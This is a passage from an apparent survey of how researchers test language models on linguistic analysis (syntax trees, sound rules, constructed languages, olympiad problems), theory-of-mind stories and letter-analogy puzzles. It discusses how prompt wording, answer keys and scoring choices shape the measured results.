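Three of the four tasks concern syntax, the structure of sentences. In the ambiguity task, the model has to judge whether a sentence is ambiguous and draw a tree diagram for each reading. In the recursion task, it has to recognise when a phrase contains another phrase of the same type, name the type of recursion, draw a tree and add one more layer. In the movement task, it has to draw a tree that shows where a word came from. Many linguists hold that "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" starts out after "arrive" and moves to the front, and the tree should mark its original place with a *t*, for "trace". The fourth task concerns phonology, the patterning of sounds, and the model has to give a sound rule of an invented language.

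Each task had one prompt template, which the researchers filled with 30 new sentences or word lists. Four models answered each of the 120 items once, giving 480 answers. Three linguistics graduate students independently marked every part of every answer as right or wrong, and a part counted as correct if at least two marked it right. A score of 0.63 means 19 correct items out of 30.

A model can write a tree as text because nested brackets carry the same information as a diagram. The researchers asked for code that the typesetting program LaTeX turns into a picture. They also specified X-bar theory, a way of structuring trees in which every phrase is built around a central word, such as the noun in a noun phrase. They chose it because it is well established, probably common in training data, and easy to grade.

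### "Eliza wanted her cast out"

This test sentence has two meanings. "Her cast" may be a plaster cast that Eliza wants out, or Eliza may want someone to throw another woman out. Brackets show the difference:

Eliza wanted ((her cast) out)

Eliza wanted (her (cast out))

o1-preview explained both readings and drew a suitable tree for each. It labelled "out" as an adjective, which is unusual, and didn't show the inner structure of "cast out", but the researchers judged the analysis correct overall.

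The other three models also replied that the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-3.5 Turbo drew two trees of roughly the right shape but labeled the wrong part as a noun phrase. GPT-4 described two readings in words, and in both of them Eliza wants to get rid of a person. In both of Llama's explanations, someone throws "her" out. GPT-4 and Llama therefore gave the correct answer, "yes", but missed the reading that involves a plaster cast.

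The yes/no question could not reveal this, because all 30 sentences in the task were ambiguous. A program that always replied "yes" would earn full marks with no ability, so g in the formula for a test score was 1. The recursion task had the same flaw, since it included no non-recursive sentences. The three older models reported recursion every time, while o1-preview denied it in three of the 30 sentences and so came last. Beguš and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models worse at some tasks. That may be so, but these results don't show whether a model recognises recursion or just agrees with everything.

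The parts of the tasks that required an actual analysis separated the models much better.

| What the model had to produce | o1-preview | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or less |
| Tree of a recursive sentence | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| Tree with the trace of a moved word | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| The surroundings in which a sound rule applies | 0.63 | under 0.14 |

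The failures were often severe. For the question about when she will arrive, GPT-4 added a second "think she" at the end of the tree, and Llama scrambled the words into "do will arrive she when think will arrive she you".

With only 30 items per task, the scores are rough. A score of 0.63 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.78. o1-preview's lead on the recursion trees, the movement trees and the sound rules is still statistically significant against each of the other models. On the ambiguity trees, it did significantly better than the other three taken together (p = .007), but no single comparison reached the usual threshold of .05 (p = .053 against GPT-4, .069 against Llama and .220 against GPT-3.5 Turbo). The p-value for GPT-3.5 Turbo is the highest, even though the estimated gap was widest there, because that estimate was very uncertain.

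### A language that doubles its fricatives

Each phonology item listed 40 words of an invented language. One list included *affo*, *pozzija*, *amessi*, *ahtapo* and *hao*. The consonants f, z, s and h are fricatives, which a speaker makes by forcing air through a narrow gap. In these words a fricative is double when it stands between two vowels. The h in *ahtapo* has a vowel before it but a consonant after it, and the h in *hao* has nothing before it, so both stay single. Linguists write the rule like this:

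fricative → double fricative / V __ V

The slash means "in these surroundings", V stands for any vowel, and the line marks the place of the changing sound.

o1-preview found this rule. Llama proposed that the consonants double before any vowel, which would turn *hao* into *hhao*. GPT-4 recognised the doubling of fricatives but placed it before unstressed vowels, although the list does not mark stress. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced seven unconnected rules, one of which, as worded, changes a velar fricative into a velar fricative.

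The graders marked separately whether the model had identified which sounds change, what they change into, and where the change happens. GPT-4, Llama and o1-preview all scored about 0.68 on the first two parts. On the third, o1-preview did better than the others, with 19 correct rules out of 30. This is partly because the prompt listed the "phones of interest", which for this language included both the single and the double fricatives. A model could therefore copy much of the first two parts and had to work out only the third.

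Some of the rules are rare in real languages. One doubles fricatives between vowels, and another voices consonants at the end of a word, where natural languages tend to do the opposite. Linguists seldom write about such rules, so a model that recalled the usual rule from a textbook would get these items wrong. This makes o1-preview's successes on them the best evidence in the study for real analysis.

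### Help in the prompt and in the marking

Naming the sounds was one of several choices that made the tasks easier. In a pilot study, Beguš and colleagues found that models did better when spaces separated the letters of the invented words. With spaces, each letter is more likely to become its own token, which keeps the spelling visible to the model. In pilot tests, models also usually broke the LaTeX code when they tried to draw the arrows linguists use to show movement, so the researchers told them in the final prompt to leave the arrows out.

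The graders had instructions to ignore errors unrelated to the skill under test. In the movement task, they graded only one kind of movement per sentence. o1-preview also treated the movement of "do" correctly in the question about when she will arrive, but its score would have been the same if it had made a mistake there.

The spaces, the missing arrows and the lenient marking are good elicitation because they remove demands that have little to do with syntax or phonology. The list of sounds also removed part of what the task was supposed to test, because a phonologist who meets a new language has to work out which sounds alternate. With that hint, o1-preview showed that it could finish an analysis someone else had started.

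Even with this help, the models still had to write working LaTeX. The older models' code often failed to compile, and the researchers had to add missing brackets before they could print the trees. The repaired trees were still wrong, so trouble with LaTeX can't fully explain the low scores. A more serious limitation is that the 30 items in each task vary the sentence but never the wording of the request, although Beguš and colleagues themselves recommend using several similar prompts or repeated runs. The prompts also didn't tell GPT-4 or Llama to reason before answering, which o1-preview does automatically. The study is therefore stronger evidence of o1-preview's abilities than of the older models' limits.

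### From a correct tree to knowledge of structure

Beguš and colleagues regard competence in a language as a precondition for analysing it. They suggest that a model's own analyses, such as its syntax trees, might show whether its fluent output rests on a grasp of sentence structure or merely on word statistics. They pay particular attention to centre embedding. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", o1-preview drew a correct tree and then added another layer of embedding: "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." The new sentence is grammatical and says that Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, and the prose expressed the worldview. The researchers argue that such sentences are so rare that a model can hardly have learned the pattern by imitation.

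The weak point is that a model must have learned the notation of X-bar theory from textbooks and papers, and may have learned a procedure for labelling sentences along with it. New test sentences rule out a memorised answer but not a memorised procedure. Computer programs called parsers drew syntax trees for decades before any program could hold a conversation, so a correct tree does not by itself imply a command of the language. Phonology provides an even clearer case, because o1-preview analysed the language with double fricatives, which consists of 40 words without meanings, despite having no competence in it. Human linguists do the same when they work out the grammar of a language they cannot speak.

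The recursion task shows the opposite case, in which models use language better than they analyze it. Adding a layer to a sentence tests use of the language, and the graders found no significant difference between o1-preview and either GPT-4 or Llama. But GPT-4 and Llama drew far worse trees than o1-preview for the same sentences, in response to the same prompt. If the trees showed the structure that guides a model's writing, GPT-4 and Llama should also have been much worse at extending the sentences.

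Failed trees have nonetheless served as evidence against language models. A 2025 paper by Murphy and colleagues, a team that included Leivada, Dentella and Günther, asked ChatGPT for a tree of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" and took the failure as a sign that it lacks fundamental principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls this argument absurd. His five-year-old child uses language very well and can neither draw a parse tree nor explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. (The sentence is also a strange choice. As Lupyan quotes it, it has three subjects and only two verbs, so no complete tree for it exists.)

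Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, give a similar example. Five-year-olds form the plurals of new nouns without knowing the word "noun", and presumably without having the concept. The knowledge people use when they talk is mostly implicit, and stating it explicitly is a separate skill that some learn later and many never learn.

Lupyan is right that a bad syntax tree doesn't show that a model lacks grammar, but he goes too far when he adds "What counts is use!", since some people, including language teachers and field linguists, do want an analysis. His preliminary tests of base models support the point about grammar. These models could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but had trouble producing ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones on request. They gained this ability after further training on a small set of instructions that contained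 no grammaticality judgments. That training probably taught the models to act on requests about grammar, since it could hardly have taught them English grammar itself.

A tree is thus evidence of how well a model can analyse a sentence in a particular notation when asked in a particular way. To learn whether this ability is connected to how the model understands sentences in ordinary use, a researcher would have to test both on the same sentence. For instance, they could check whether a model that draws only one tree for "Eliza wanted her cast out" also misses the plaster cast reading when the sentence appears in a story.

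### Learning a language from a grammar book

Models may be relying on textbooks, and one remedy is to test them on a language that no textbook describes. For *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had linguistics students at Cambridge and Oxford construct a language called Camlang. Each of its features occurs in some real language, but no known language has the same combination. A single word can have many parts. *Lichéwcymyśür*, which means "when you are answering", has seven, and none of them looks as it does in the dictionary because sound rules change them all when they meet.

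The test consists of 47 everyday questions translated into Camlang, such as how a cat could get to another continent, with six possible answers each. The solver receives a grammar book and a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. When the questions were in English, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 got 98 and 96 per cent right. In Camlang, both answered 22 correctly, or 47 per cent, while guessing would give 17 per cent. A first-year linguistics student at Oxford answered 41 correctly, or 87 per cent.

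Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could not turn explicit rules into understanding, since the English scores show that they knew the answers. The gap between the English and invented-language scores is too large for chance, but its size depends on how the model is given the grammar and dictionary. With the full text of both in the prompt, o3 scored 47 per cent, but when it had to search them as files, it scored 28 per cent. The dictionary lists only the basic forms of words while the questions contain inflected ones, so a search for a word as printed may find nothing. Since a choice unrelated to grammar made this much difference, and Liu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, 47 per cent is best read as a minimum for what these models could do with the grammar and dictionary.

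In another respect, the figure overstates the models' ability. Linguists who checked the reasoning behind the correct answers found that most came from matching a few dictionary words to a likely option. GPT-5 sometimes followed the grammar, usually incompletely, while o3 showed little sign of doing so. The human comparison is also based on only one person, who had some training and took eleven minutes per question, while GPT-5 took less than two.

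Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, made the task simpler by stating the rule in the prompt and asking the model to apply it. For example, a model told to put the verb first should turn "the cat caught the fish" into "caught the cat the fish". The test combined 45 sentences with nine sets of rules, most of them inspired by real languages such as Welsh and Turkish. In early trials, models struggled when one long prompt contained all the rules, so the researchers had them change one feature at a time. Even then, the models differed widely, and they handled common patterns better than rare ones. Moving the object to the front of a sentence is no harder in principle than moving it to the middle, and the prompt states the rule in either case, so the difference suggests that models rely on familiarity with a pattern as well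 as on the instruction.

Familiar vocabulary helps in a similar way. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models translate 21 existing constructed languages. Interlingua borrows its words from natural languages, so an English speaker can guess that "esseres human" means "human beings". Kotava's words don't resemble those of natural languages. When translating into English, the openly available models averaged 35.2 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation for languages with borrowed vocabularies, and 14.5 for those with invented ones. The benchmark tests whether models can use a language rather than analyze it, and an invented language is not necessarily new to a model. Camlang's designers made most of its words from scratch to avoid such familiarity.

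### Field notes and facts about 2,660 languages

Field linguists work with sentences that carry a gloss, a line that labels each part of each word, and they collect a language's rules in a reference grammar. *LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took 19,612 glossed sentences from the grammars of 18 little-studied languages, removed one word from each, and asked models to choose the missing word from four options. DeepSeek-R1 32B, the best of the ten models, scored 40 per cent when the prompt contained only the sentence. Its score rose to 48 per cent when the prompt added the glosses, 66 per cent when it also included the relevant passage of the grammar, and 81 per cent with an English translation as well.

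Yang and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that models can connect a stated rule with an example. The step from 48 to 66 per cent supports this, but gains from the translation are weaker evidence. The researchers could not reliably remove the missing word's meaning from the English line, so a model may find the answer there without using any grammar. Results for the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 suggest that this matters considerably. It scored 44 per cent with the sentence alone and 69 per cent with only the translation added. Adding both the glosses and the grammar passage raised its score by just five more points.

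The models also had to interpret abbreviations, which is a separate skill from reasoning. Grammars use many of them, and the prompts did not explain them. In one item from Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, the translation was "Do it here / with the tools here." DeepSeek chose *zane*, "here", but the answer was *zane=me*, whose ending expresses "with". The gloss marked this ending only as INS, for "instrumental". Some of the wrong answers may therefore be failures to decode a label. Contamination of the training data, by contrast, would raise scores. All ten models beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing even when they saw only the sentence. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data included some of the grammars, since all of them are free online.

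*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey with less encouraging results. It turned the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages, into multiple-choice questions, such as how large a given language's consonant inventory is. GPT-4o averaged 36.7 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for random guessing and 53.9 per cent for always choosing the most common answer in the database.

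These questions test recall rather than analysis. The model gets the name of a language but no data from it, so it can only remember or guess, just like a linguist who had never studied Maricopa, a language of Arizona. GPT-4o scored 25 per cent on Maricopa and 70 per cent on English. The prompt ended with "Do not explain," which left the models little room to work anything out. All three models in the survey were also well behind the best available by the time it appeared. The result is good evidence that these models had patchy knowledge of small languages, but it doesn't show much about what a model can do with a page of examples.

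### A gold medal from the olympiad jury

The International Linguistics Olympiad sets that task for secondary-school students. They receive a small amount of data from a language they have probably never seen, work out the rules, translate new material and explain their reasoning. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models the five individual problems of the 2026 contest before anyone outside the olympiad's committees had seen them, which rules out leaked answers. Members of the official jury graded five systems with the students' marking schemes, without knowing which system had written which solution. At least two jury members marked each problem. Unlike the graders of the syntax trees, they could give partial credit, and they awarded separate points for each rule that a solution stated correctly.

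Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. These explanations covered grammar, sounds, colour words and kinship terms in five languages with very little text on the web. The scores are far stronger evidence of analytical ability than 19 correct sound rules with the sounds supplied in advance. They also make the Camlang result outdated, since it came from models a year older.

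To test whether the two models already knew the languages, Sánchez and colleagues reran the problems without the languages' names and background information. Claude's score for final answers, which were marked automatically, fell from 60.1 to 57.2. This change is well within the margin of error, though the margin is wide enough to hide a moderate effect. Only Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, showed a clear drop. The models might still have recognised the words themselves, which stayed in the problems. But prior knowledge evidently didn't put Claude ahead, because GPT 5.6 Sol did much worse on the problems despite being much better at picking out real words of the five languages (75 per cent correct against Claude's 52.5).

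The same project shows how much elicitation can improve a weak model. In an open competition, 46 teams entered systems that had to run within half an hour on one modest graphics processor. The winner used the same 14-billion-parameter model as the organisers but raised the score on the automatic scale from 9.4 to 19.8 by changing how the program generated and handled its answers. One change involved a default setting that discourages a model from repeating characters. Repetition is common in the words of these languages, so the setting had made correct answers less likely. Teams that made their model answer in JSON lost almost five points on average. Still, the jury gave the winning entry only 5.9 points, which would have put it in the bottom 5 per cent of contestants.

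Schneider and Anastasopoulos point out that each Olympiad problem has a single correct solution and carefully chosen data that suffice to find it, while a linguist in the field works with gaps and ambiguities. A puzzle's format also affects how partial understanding of a grammar changes the score. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted translation puzzles into matching puzzles by shuffling the English sentences. On the matching version, both experienced student solvers and language models tended to solve a puzzle completely or fail it entirely.

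The jurors also noticed that students tended to build one compact account of the whole problem, while the models explained one assignment at a time, often at length and with needlessly complicated rules. Some students identified the Komnzo element *-a-*, which marks sentences set in the less recent past, but no model did. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini first wrote that the language forms its names for objects by doubling its colour words. A later assignment included a direct question about how the colour terms arise, and Gemini correctly answered that some come from doubling and others from comparisons. It had the data for this answer from the start. The researchers had prompted the models for a separate explanation with each assignment, which may have caused some of the inconsistency.

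## Faux pas stories: how a question's wording changed the verdict on social reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe, want or intend. The best-known test of it is the false-belief task, in which a character looks for an object that somebody has moved. A harder test uses stories about a faux pas, a remark that offends someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten a relevant fact. In 2023 GPT-4 did badly on this test until researchers changed the wording of one question. A weaker model did very well with the original wording, but apparently because it tended to give the answer that happened to be correct in every story.

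### Jill's new curtains

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave 15 such stories to people and to language models. In one of them, Jill has just put up the curtains she bought for her new house when her best friend Lisa comes round. Lisa calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill is "going to get some new ones". Four questions accompany the story:

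1. Did somebody say something they should not have said?
2. What did they say that they should not have said?
3. A question that checks whether the reader followed the events.
4. Did Lisa know that the curtains were new?

In every story, the correct answer to the first question is "yes" and the correct answer to the last is "no". The reader has to infer both by realising that Jill will feel hurt and that Lisa probably wouldn't have said what she did if she had known.

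Under the original rules, a participant must answer all four questions correctly. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last one, giving a point for "no" and nothing for any other answer, including "it is unclear". They did this partly because several people had answered "no" to the first question, reasoning that a speaker who didn't know had done nothing wrong. Scoring by the original rules lowered the human scores but did not change how people and models ranked.

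The faux pas test was one of five. The others covered false beliefs, irony, hints, and "strange stories" in which a character lies, bluffs or misunderstands and the participant must explain why. The researchers wrote new items for the four tests whose materials were already public, in case the models had memorised the old ones. At first 250 people took part, about 50 per test, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open chat model from Meta, each took every test in 15 separate chats so that nothing carried over between them. Five researchers graded the free-form answers, and two graders who scored the same answers agreed more than 95 per cent of the time.

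People and models were all almost perfect on the false-belief test. On irony, hints and strange stories, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people and LLaMA2-70B scored significantly lower. The order reversed on the faux pas test, where GPT-4 scored well below people and LLaMA2-70B scored above them, with a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions. GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right on this test. New stories produced much the same pattern, so memorisation was not the main reason for these results.

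### Asking which is more likely

Nearly all the errors of the two GPT models were replies that the story did not contain enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew. Both models also correctly indicated that the listener would feel hurt.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might identify several possibilities but fail to rank them. Or it might conclude that the speaker most likely didn't know, but not commit to that answer because the story leaves it open, which they called hyperconservatism.

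The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that scores hardly rose when the team re-marked the answers and gave credit whenever a model mentioned ignorance as a possibility. Changing the question had a much larger effect. In a story about a toy aeroplane, the researchers had first asked whether Richard remembered that James had given it to him. They then asked whether it was more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember. With this wording, all of GPT-4's answers were correct. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it missed the offence in about 9 per cent of cases.

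GPT-4's first answer was defensible, since Lisa probably didn't know about the curtains but could have known and been rude. The same caution would be scored as correct on some questions in the bias test BBQ, where the right answer is "not answerable". Most people apparently took the question about Lisa as a request for the natural reading of the story. Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 took it differently because OpenAI had trained it to avoid making things up. That is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 without this training for comparison.

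We also can't tell much from the perfect score about how GPT-4 reached its answers. When the models added an explanation, it was most often circular. For example, one model answered that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she had made the comment "without realizing" that Jill had just bought them.

### Stories in which the speaker knew

All 15 stories contain a faux pas, so a program that always answered "did not know" would score 100 per cent under either wording. Similarly, every sentence in the ambiguity task of Beguš and colleagues was ambiguous. The table shows how three ways of answering would score, including on a kind of story that the original test lacks.

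| Way of answering | Faux pas, "Did she know?" | Faux pas, "Which is more likely?" | Speaker knew, "Which is more likely?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers what the speaker knew and commits to it | right | right | right |
| Infers it, but commits only to a likelihood | wrong | right | right |
| Always answers "did not know" | right | right | wrong |

GPT-4's results so far fit the second row. They also fit a model that avoids answering yes or no but defaults to "did not know" when it has to choose. To tell these explanations apart, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion he meets Amanda, a former English classmate. In the faux pas version she describes a "super awkward" boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't come. In the neutral version she asks where the bar is, and in the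 third she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is. The question each time was whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was that boy.

Each model answered every version in 15 separate chats, giving 90 answers for each type of ending. Another 900 people judged one version each. Compared with the neutral ending, people more often chose "did not know" after a faux pas and "knew" after a remark that implied knowledge. GPT-4's answers shifted in the same two directions, so a fixed habit cannot explain them. But GPT-4 was still more cautious than people, declining to choose in 42 of 90 neutral cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Even when the remark implied knowledge, it declined in 17 of 90 cases, while none of the 298 people did.

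LLaMA2-70B chose "did not know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so the story had some influence. But its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge (p = 0.18). Strachan and colleagues concluded that the model's apparent superiority was illusory and possibly reflected a bias towards attributing ignorance. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but a model that understood these stories better than people do should have shown a large one.

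The opening question, about whether somebody said something they should not have said, revealed a second habit. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B found an offensive remark even when Amanda had only asked for the bar. The second question may have encouraged this, because it presupposes that somebody said something wrong. But GPT-4 received the same question, and its answers were close to people's.

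When a reworded question raises a score, either the new wording removed an obstacle or it made the model's usual answer match the answer key. Only items with a different correct answer can tell us which happened. The grammar test described earlier revealed the models' bias towards "yes" because half its sentences were ungrammatical. The faux pas test had no such items until the researchers wrote them. Without them, LLaMA2-70B would have counted as the best of the three models at understanding tactless remarks.

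### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

An earlier dispute over false-belief stories had concerned the same problem. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, had models complete short stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. The model should continue "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", and a sentence about the real contents with "popcorn". In the first version of the study, text-davinci-003 solved 90 per cent of such tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language.

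Ullman (2023) responded in the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which tested the model on eight altered stories in which the character should no longer hold the false belief. The model usually predicted the false belief anyway. It gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when the bag was transparent, 98 per cent when she could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark himself would think the cat was in the basket.

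Some of these results depended on trivial details. With the transparent bag, the most likely completion of "She loves eating" was "popcorn", at 58 per cent. Ullman had first reported "chocolate" for this prompt as well, but traced the error to an accidental double space in the prompt.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a program answers 100 easy multiplication questions but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, even though it scores above 99 per cent. As noted earlier, one clean success establishes a capability for the item tested, but Ullman was asking whether the success extends to other items.

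Kosinski replied by making the test stricter. In the revised version, each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. In one control, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. With two prompts per story, a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task. The score of text-davinci-003 fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski corrected the items, and to 20 per cent when he added the controls. GPT-4 solved 95 per cent of the original tasks and 75 per cent of the revised ones. The latter score was about the same as that of six-year-old children in earlier studies.

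Kosinski took the drop in the older model's score as a sign that superficial patterns had helped it. But the scoring rule could explain some of the drop. A task had only four prompts without the controls and 16 with them. If text-davinci-003 solved 60 per cent of the four-prompt tasks and its errors were independent, it would solve 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent, of the 16-prompt tasks, even if the controls were no harder for it than the other stories. Separate scores for true and false beliefs would show whether it tended to predict false ones. Ullman's probabilities are more direct evidence of such a tendency, because a model that assigns a wrong answer a probability of 95 per cent or more is not making an occasional slip.

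Kosinski also objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures cannot show how often a model succeeds. This is true, but Ullman's argument did not depend on a failure rate. Kosinski's stronger objection was that text-davinci-003 might have failed because it had not learned what "transparent" implies, just as children have failed an intelligence-test item because they did not know what a regatta was.

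Later work supports this. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. As with the faux pas question, this may not be successful elicitation, because a model told that Sam recognises the popcorn may only have to repeat the word.

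People also struggle with these alterations. Strachan and colleagues gave versions of Ullman's cat story and two similar stories to 757 people. Like the models, many people predicted that a character would look in the old place even when the containers were transparent or the object was in plain view on top of them. People did better when the person who moved the object had told the character about the plan in advance, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed that version too. All these stories kept a statement that the character "doesn't know what happened" in the room, which may have misled both people and models.

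Ullman has since accepted part of this criticism. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) acknowledge that altered stories add task demands, such as reasoning about physical objects. They recommend using control conditions for those demands and measuring human scores instead of assuming that people would get everything right. They also point out that the models still did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. In their view, much of the dispute comes from two different questions: whether a model gives the answers people give, and whether it arrives at them the way people do. Kosinski's scores are mainly evidence about the first question, and the results from Ullman's altered stories are mainly evidence about the second.

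### Altered stories and newer models

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have learned the answers. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote a new story for each of his alterations. They tested models that write a chain of thought before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, and graded the models' reasons as well as their answers. These models handled altered stories and prompts more reliably than models that don't write one. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably, not that they have a new kind of social reasoning.

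An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave a probability of almost 100 per cent to the container where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o often chose the object's true location or the container that now stood where the correct container had been.

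In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose using transparent containers to check newer models. They argue that if a model still predicts a false belief, its developers have probably trained it on such tasks. The human results count against this interpretation, because many people made the same prediction without such training.

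Extra instructions do not help every model. *UniToMBench* (2025) compared models' answers to faux pas questions with and without a prompt to first consider what each character knows. The prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.8 to 70.7 per cent, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 73.8 to 65 and GPT-3.5's from 32.9 to 9.3. GPT-4o therefore scored higher than GPT-4o-mini with the prompt but lower without it, which a researcher who tried only one version would have missed.

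A newer kind of test replaces the question with a planning task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would lead other characters to hold particular beliefs, without talking them into it. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though changes of context affected it more than them. The models also answered ordinary questions about the beliefs involved in each task. For some models, a wrong answer predicted failure at the matching planning task, but for GPT-5 it did not.

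## Puzzles: failures of reasoning, or of counting and writing out

Software can check answers to puzzles with fixed rules, which avoids one difficulty of stories about tactless guests. But solving a puzzle takes bookkeeping as well as reasoning, such as finding a letter's place in a list or writing out hundreds of moves, and a solver who understands the puzzle can still fail at the bookkeeping. Researchers disagree about whether models fail on letter puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi because of the reasoning or the bookkeeping.

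### The letter after r

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people answer *ijl*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The answer *ijd* also follows a rule (make the last letter a d), but few people find it as natural. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students many such problems, some with complications such as a second string in reverse order. GPT-3 did better than the students overall, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

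The ordinary alphabet appears so often in training data that a model might complete these strings out of habit. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply, while people's stayed high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reported a larger study with 263 participants and three OpenAI models. It moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new order with each problem.

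One shuffled alphabet from the debate begins with these 14 letters:

"x y l k w b f z t n j r q a"

Suppose that *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*. What should *t n j r* change to? The last letter has changed from k to w, which comes right after k in this alphabet, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after r is q, so the answer is *t n j q*. A solver who mistakenly went back to the ordinary alphabet would write *t n j s*. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so *x y l k* becomes *x y l b* and the answer is *t n j a*.

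People got 75 per cent of the problems without complications right, averaged over all the alphabets, while GPT-3 got 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 and GPT-3.5 35. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models' scores dropped, especially with symbols. The gap was smaller on problems with three complications, where people scored 26 per cent and GPT-4 19.5.

The conditions somewhat favoured the human participants. They had solved a practice problem and seen its solution, and they could think before answering. The models had no worked example, and the prompt ended with an open bracket that left room only for the answer. Lewis and Mitchell kept the prompts simple because they were testing a claim about what models can do without examples or special prompting.

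### Counting by program

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that problems with a shuffled alphabet test precise counting as well as analogy, because a model has to convert letters into positions in a list. Language models are known to count badly. The researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, but didn't tell it to use code for these problems. It typically wrote a program to look up the letters' positions and then did about as well as people, whereas without code it did much worse than people.

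The two conditions differed in more than access to code. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the prompt with code let it write out its reasoning first. The researchers also had it try again whenever it declined to answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the written reasoning, and a third condition with reasoning but no code would have shown how much.

Counting also explains failures on the two-step problems better than failures on the one-step ones. Solving the worked item requires knowing which letter is next to r, not that r is the twelfth letter. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could mostly name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. A model might still fail because it loses track when it has to find the rule and apply it without writing anything down.

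Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments used numbers instead of an alphabet. The task was to fill in the missing entry in a three-by-three grid. GPT-4 got 81 per cent right when the gap was always in the bottom right-hand corner, but only 48 per cent when it could be anywhere. People scored 72 and 77 per cent. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. A gap at the end suits a program that continues text, because the answer is what comes next. The original format may therefore have made the task easier for models for reasons unrelated to analogy.

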